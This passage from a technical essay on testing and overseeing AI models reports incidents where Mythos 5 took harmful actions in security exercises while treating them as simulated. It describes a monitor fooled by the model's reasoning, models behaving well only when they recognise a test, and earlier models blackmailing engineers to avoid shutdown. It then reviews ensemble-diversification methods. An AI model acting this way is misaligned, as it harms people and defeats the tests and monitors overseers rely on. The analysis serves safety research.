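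But the prompts don't fully explain the models' behaviour. In one experiment, giving Mythos 5 stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but did not significantly change what it did. Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased in favour of continuing the task. The company does not report rerunning the exercises from the start with accurate prompts, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour the false statement caused.

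Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence. It gave separate copies the output of one action at a time, without the rest of the conversation, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real, whereas during the incident the model had clearly identified evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%. Judging isolated outputs is a different task from working through a long exercise, but the gap suggests that what the models had already read and done strongly affected their judgement.

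The models' interpretation of the situation then affected the checks on them. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which used another Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, which led it to treat the setting as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's investigators made a similar mistake. Anthropic's first account, published in July 2026, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements.

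Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. None of them included a security exercise that had both signs of being simulated and signs of being real, and that could not be solved within its scope. More tests of the existing kinds would probably have missed the problem.

### When a model recognizes a test

A recognizable format can link tests that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose that a model with a proxy goal misbehaves in half of the situations it takes to be real, but always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it has a separate 90% chance of recognizing each test, it passes any one of them with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, and it passes 50 in a row with probability

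$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08.$$

If a model with the intended goal always passes, the 50 passes favour the intended goal by about 13 to 1. But suppose that the tests share a format, and that there is a 90% chance that the model recognizes the format and therefore every test. The probability that it passes all 50 is then

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5^{50} \approx 0.9,$$

and the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. Fifty more tests in the same format would hardly change it.

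This is a practical concern for current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reported that the model was aware of being evaluated and reasoned about being graded at significant rates. Counting how often a model says it suspects a test measures this awareness only roughly, since the model may not say everything it has inferred.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated security exercise and ran each model on it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. The results therefore don't measure how often the models would do the same if they believed everything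 was real.

Training may strengthen this tendency. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. A test that looks like those environments can trigger the same assumption in any version of the model.

Developers can also create the problem by training on cases that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that puts models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In earlier versions of such dilemmas, some models had blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training older Claude models on similar cases improved their scores on the test but not their results in separate audits. The models may have learned to behave well only in that kind of story, which would raise their scores as much as learning to behave well in general.

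Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This brought the model's own misbehaviour on the test close to zero, although giving advice is different from facing a dilemma. A good score is stronger evidence when the training didn't resemble the test, because the model had less opportunity to learn the test's format.

### Separating the testers from one another

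A developer can reduce these risks by having different people write separate specifications. Changing only the form of a specification is not enough. Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three different languages, but one person had written them all, so Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in syntax. Ramamoorthy and colleagues used two independently written formal specifications and checked them against each other mathematically before anyone wrote the programs. For an AI model, the people who write separate versions of a prompt could each decide what the model should do in the same set of cases, then compare the resulting answer keys.

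Some testers should also not know which flaw the developer suspects, so that they don't confine their search to it. A developer can measure how well such testers do with a blind audit, in which one team prepares models, some with hidden flaws, and another team looks for the flaws without being told what they are. Because the organizers know the right answers, they can check the auditors' findings against a standard that doesn't depend on the auditors' own judgment. Blinding doesn't guarantee success. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the blinded team correctly judged whether a model was hiding its abilities for only one of five models, and for two after it gained more access. Auditors may also do better or worse on accidental flaws than on planted ones.

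A model from the same family as the one under test should not write all the tests or grade all the answers. A model from another developer will still share some of its errors, so people should write some of the tests too. Reading the model's reasoning can also mislead testers. The copies of Mythos 5 had the same weights as the model in the incident, but they recognized the evidence it had explained away because they had not seen its earlier reasoning. Testers and graders should therefore decide what counts as a failure before they read the model's explanation of its behaviour.

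Records of real use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But serious failures may be rare in real use, and the harm happens before anyone discovers them. Searches can also miss failures. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, which came to light while the company was assembling material for METR, an outside evaluation organization. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity, although it used Claude to review the transcripts flagged in the first stage. Having people review a sample without seeing Claude's verdicts would give a more independent check.

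Knight and Leveson observed that hardware engineers work out what could cause every copy to fail at once and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different.

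## Training models to disagree on purpose

To make models fail differently, developers can train several on the same data and penalize them for solving the task in the same way. Each model still has to fit the training data, so the penalty favours different rules that all fit. An ordinary ensemble, in which only the seed changes, seldom finds such rules because simplicity bias can lead every model to the simplest rule.

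### Penalizing the use of the same features

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) compares models by their input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how much its output would change if each input rose slightly, so an input the model ignores has a gradient of zero. For example, a classifier might have two inputs, one describing the background of a photograph and the other the animal in it. Two models with gradients of (2, 0) and (3, 0) both use only the background, and multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 6. If the second model instead uses only the animal, with a gradient of (0, 3), the sum is 0.

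This sum, called the dot product, is their measure of similarity:

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Here $h$ is the input, $g_i(h)$ is the highest score that model $i$ gives to any label, and $\nabla_h$ is the gradient. With $n$ models and $K$ training examples, training minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_{ij}(h_k),$$

where $R(g_i)$ is the error of model $i$ on the training data and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Models with different gradients can agree on the training examples, but their predictions drift apart on inputs further away.

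Teney and colleagues tested the method on images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. In the training images, any one block was enough to predict the label. To find out which block a model used, they made four test sets, each with all but one block randomized. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 32 models on each test set, averaged over five repetitions. The last column gives the accuracy of the same kind of network when only the block left unrandomized in that test set predicted the label in training.

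| Block that still predicts the label | New seeds only | With the penalty | Trained on that block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Object | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

Without the penalty, all 32 models used the digit, and their accuracy fell to chance when it was randomized. With the penalty, each of the other blocks was used by some of the models. Finding models that used the harder blocks took a larger set. With eight models instead of 32, the best accuracy on the object was only 55.8%.

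In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) work out which combinations of inputs a first model relies on, remove these from every training example, and train a second model on what is left. On a set of photographs with two classes, they measured the share of the more accurate model's mistakes that the other model also made. It was about 96% for two models trained independently and 79% with their method. Most mistakes were still shared, perhaps because some photographs are hard to classify by any feature.

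### Rewarding different predictions on unlabelled inputs

D-BAT, the method that Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose, compares predictions instead of gradients. It needs a second set of inputs, unlike the training inputs, for which nobody has to supply labels. The developer trains a first model $h_1$ in the ordinary way, then trains a second model $h_2$ to minimize

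$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{(x,y)} L(h_2(x), y) + \alpha \sum_{\tilde x} A(\tilde x)\right).$$

$L$ is the error of the second model on a training input $x$ with label $y$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. $A$ measures how much the two models agree on an unlabelled input $\tilde x$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of this term. For a yes-or-no question to which the models answer "yes" with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$,

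$$A = -\log\big[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the models answer differently if each draws its answer independently. If both models give the same answer a probability of 0.9, the expression is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.7. If the second model's probability for that answer drops to 0.1, the expression rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.2.

In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a picture of a coat or a dress. Both halves predicted the label in training, but only the clothing did in the test. An ordinary model scored 52.9%. The better of the two D-BAT models scored 94.8% when the unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images, and 89.0% when they showed other kinds of clothing. With cars and trucks in place of coats and dresses, the corresponding D-BAT scores were 73.3% and 58.0%, so the choice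 of unlabelled images can matter a great deal.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that two models can disagree on every input and still use the same features, because one may simply reverse the other's answers. Their method, DivDis, therefore aims for predictions that are statistically independent. It trains one network with several heads, which are separate output layers that each make their own prediction. The penalty is the mutual information between two heads, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

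$$I_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled inputs on which head $i$ answers $a$ and head $j$ answers $b$, while $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are the shares for each head alone. If each head answers "yes" on half the inputs, the mutual information is one bit whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero if knowing one head's answer does not help predict the other's.

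A head that says "yes" to everything would also have zero mutual information with the others. To prevent this, the full objective includes a term $D_i$ that penalizes head $i$ if its overall mix of answers is far from the expected one:

$$\sum_i L_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_i.$$

$L_i$ is the error of head $i$ on the labelled training data, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. After training, the developer gets labels for a few of the inputs on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that is right on the most of them.

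Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds. In training, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where a model was least accurate. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models. Using labels to choose the better model from the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, presumably because neither model relied enough on the bird.

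### Choosing between the coin and the right-hand end

CoinRun can illustrate the whole procedure, although these experiments did not use it. The methods train classifiers, so the example uses a hypothetical classifier that labels each run a success or failure based on its last frame. A developer could then use that label as the reward for training an agent.

The labelled frames come from ordinary levels. Successful runs end with the agent on the coin at the right-hand end, and failed runs end somewhere else. "The agent is on the coin" and "the agent is at the right-hand end" therefore both fit every label. The developer also collects unlabelled frames from levels with the coin in random places and trains two heads with DivDis. Say that these frames divide equally into four kinds:

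| Last frame | Head that looks for the coin | Head that looks for the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| On the coin, at the right-hand end | Success | Success |
| On the coin, halfway along | Success | Failure |
| At the right-hand end, coin elsewhere | Failure | Success |
| Neither on the coin nor at the end | Failure | Failure |

If both heads detected the right-hand end, they would agree on every frame and have one bit of mutual information. The heads in the table agree on half the frames and have zero mutual information, so training favours this pair.

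The developer now asks a person to label a frame that shows the agent on the coin, halfway along the level. If the person calls it a success, the developer keeps the first head. An agent trained on that head's outputs would have a reason to seek the coin, while one trained on the other head's outputs would learn to run to the right-hand end. If the labeller makes random mistakes one time in twenty, taking the majority of three labels would pick the wrong head less than 1% of the time. But a labeller who believes the game is about finishing levels would pick the wrong head every time.

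Choosing frames by disagreement saves labels. If only 2% of the unlabelled frames separated the two readings, a developer who labelled frames at random would need to label about 50 on average to find one. Sorting by disagreement would put those frames first. Lee and colleagues experimented with images that joined a digit to a car or a truck, and a single label chosen this way was enough to find the better head.

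### Failing together less often than chance

The theory behind making components deliberately different comes from reliability engineering. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) considers an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If one pump fails, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Components from manufacturers that tested for different kinds of stress may have different weaknesses.

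Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, had already added this idea to Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. In their version, the difficulty of an input $x$ depends on the development method, and is $\theta_A(x)$ for method A and $\theta_B(x)$ for method B. If one picks a program from each of two methods independently, then on a random input

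$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Unlike a variance, it can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

For example, suppose inputs are split evenly between two kinds. Programs written by method A fail on 9% of the first kind and 1% of the second, while programs written by method B fail on 1% of the first and 9% of the second. Every program then fails on 5% of inputs overall. Two programs written by method A fail together on 0.41% of inputs, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. A program written by method A and one written by method B fail together on only 0.09%.

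A negative covariance is hard to establish in practice. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. Bishop describes one natural cause of negative correlation, found in programs for a nuclear reactor. Some pairs of faults never caused a joint failure, because one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0.

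Mixing methods can help even when the covariance is positive. Since $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B] \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}[\theta_A^2] + \mathbb{E}[\theta_B^2]\right),$$

so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of two A programs and two B programs. It can still be worse than the better of those pairs. If A programs fail on 1% of every kind of input and B programs on 50%, a mixed pair fails together on 0.5% of inputs and two A programs on only 0.01%.

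Models trained to disagree on a yes-or-no question resemble the reactor faults. When their answers differ, exactly one is wrong, so they cannot fail together. But a model that merely reversed the other's answers would also prevent joint failure. Avoiding joint failure is useful when one correct model is enough, as with the two pumps. For instance, a developer could have two models monitor an agent and stop it if either flags a problem, though this would cause more false alarms. But Littlewood and colleagues note that in a majority vote, three programs written by different methods can do worse than three written by one method, even if the individual programs are equally reliable.

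### Differences that don't help

Any difference between models lowers the penalties, whether or not it concerns the goal. With D-BAT, the second model might learn to recognize the unlabelled images and reverse the first model's answers only on those. It would fit the training data and disagree as required, but would still use the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning a new feature. In the CoinRun example, this could happen if all the levels with a moved coin also had a new background.

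DivDis penalizes a head that reverses every answer, but a head could reverse half of them based on an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the sky. Developers can make this less likely by generating the unlabelled inputs the same way as the training inputs, except for the features they suspect. They can also check the chosen model on new separating inputs that look different.

Training more models raises the chance that one of them uses the right feature, but Teney and colleagues don't guarantee that one will. A model may mix the right feature with a wrong one if too few models are trained, and several models may each use only part of the right feature if too many are trained.

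The gains are also smaller on ordinary photographs, whose features aren't separated into blocks. When Teney and colleagues trained 64 models to recognize people's actions in photographs, the penalty raised the best model's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. On photographs of everyday items, D-BAT raised single-model accuracy only from 50.4% to 51.1%, a difference within the variation between runs.

### Finding inputs that separate the goals

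D-BAT and DivDis need unlabelled inputs on which the rival goals lead to different outputs. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the second model will switch from colour to shape in a simplified case where colour and shape each predict the label perfectly, but the proof requires unlabelled inputs that combine the colours and shapes in new ways. If every unlabelled CoinRun frame came from a level with the coin at the right-hand end, the two readings of the goal would never lead to different actions.

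A few separating frames may not be enough either. If the two heads disagreed on only 2% of frames and each predicted "success" half the time, their mutual information would be about 0.86 bits, close to the one bit for identical heads. Disagreeing about an irrelevant difference that affected more frames would reduce the penalty further. Minimax regret training also depends on which levels are available, although it can make rare separating levels more common.

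The gradient penalty avoids this problem during training because it compares models on the training examples themselves. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, also do without extra inputs. They adapted D-BAT to the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet by having the models disagree on hard training examples. The weight of the disagreement term for example $n$ is

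$$w_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's error on that example and $\bar\ell$ is its average error on the current batch. Harder examples get more weight, but all the weights are small early in training, when the models do badly on everything. To save computing time, the method compares only one random pair of models at each step and trains only the last two layers of each.

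An ensemble of 50 models trained this way scored 50.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers find difficult. An ensemble of 50 models with different seeds scored 38.8%, and a single model scored 37.9%. Ensembles of five models trained with versions of D-BAT and DivDis scored 37.8% and 36.3%, no better than the single model.

The new method made the models disagree. On photographs from unfamiliar categories, one ensemble of five models gave an average of 4.11 different answers per image, compared with 1.23 for five models trained from different random seeds. On ordinary test images, the same ensemble averaged only 1.36. But another ensemble, which was the best at detecting corrupted images, gave five different answers to almost every ordinary image as well, so at most one of the five could be right.

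If the training data never separate the goals, hard training examples can't replace inputs that do. A CoinRun level with many monsters is hard, but the coin is still at the right-hand end. Training models to disagree on that level isn't particularly likely to make any of them learn about coins.

### What a shared pretrained network leaves out

Many of these experiments save computing time by building all the models on one pretrained network with fixed weights. Pagliardini and colleagues criticize this part of Teney and colleagues' method because none of the models can use a feature that the pretrained network has discarded. The experiment with four blocks did not use a pretrained network, but the one on people's activities did. Morwani and colleagues and Rubinstein and colleagues also kept most of a pretrained network fixed.

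Morwani and colleagues argue that networks pretrained on large, varied datasets contain many useful features that fine-tuning leaves unused. A developer can test for a particular feature by training a new head on labelled separating inputs. If the head can't learn to tell whether the agent is on the coin, the pretrained network has probably lost that information, and no penalty on the heads will restore it. D-BAT avoids this limitation when it trains each model as a separate network, but that takes more compute.

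Heads on a fixed network can also end up nearly identical even when the network contains enough features. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained such heads to classify satellite images correctly but to disagree on blurred copies of them. Three networks with five heads each matched or beat five complete models at recognizing unfamiliar images from two other collections, with about 38% fewer weights. Blurring needs no new images, but it doesn't move any objects, so it would not separate the two readings of CoinRun.

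### Choosing which model is right

Disagreement shows that the training data allows more than one solution, but not which model has the intended goal. Identifying that model requires outside information. Teney and colleagues avoided the problem in their main results by reporting whichever model did best on the test data, which gives the accuracy of a perfect choice. They also tested one model on a second collection of images without choosing again, and it still did better than the best model trained without the penalty.

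Averaging the models' predictions avoids having to choose one model, but it works well only if enough of the models use the right features. In the experiment on people's activities, the average of 64 models trained with the penalty scored 66.1%, compared with 63.1% for 64 trained without it. Teney and colleagues think the penalty helped because the more complex features happened to be the right ones in that dataset, and warn that the benefit is not universal.

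The number of labels needed grows with the number of models. If 64 models all guess at random on yes-or-no inputs, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets all four of four labels right, but only about a 0.1% chance that one gets all 16 of 16 right. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels. On the birds, even four labels gave better results than two other methods did with 128.

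A person can sometimes choose between the heads without new labels. Lee and colleagues mapped the image regions that influenced each head and found that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle matters can pick the second head using the maps for a single training image. This works only if the person knows the intended rule and the maps are accurate.

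### From classifiers to reward models

All of these experiments trained classifiers, nearly always for images. None trained a language model to write answers or a reward model to score them, so their results don't show how well the approach would work for those models.

With reward models, the procedure might start from preference data in which the better answer is usually also the longer one. A developer would collect unlabelled pairs of answers, some with a short, accurate answer and a long, padded one, and train two reward models to make independent choices on these pairs. People would then judge the pairs on which the models differed most.

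Text has many more irrelevant features than a picture with two halves, so the second reward model might learn to judge by tone or layout instead of quality. The people judging the pairs may themselves favour long answers, and their labels would then select the wrong reward model. When the developer trains a language model against the chosen reward model, the language model's answers may become unlike any in the original pairs. The developer would then have to collect new pairs from the trained model and repeat the comparison.
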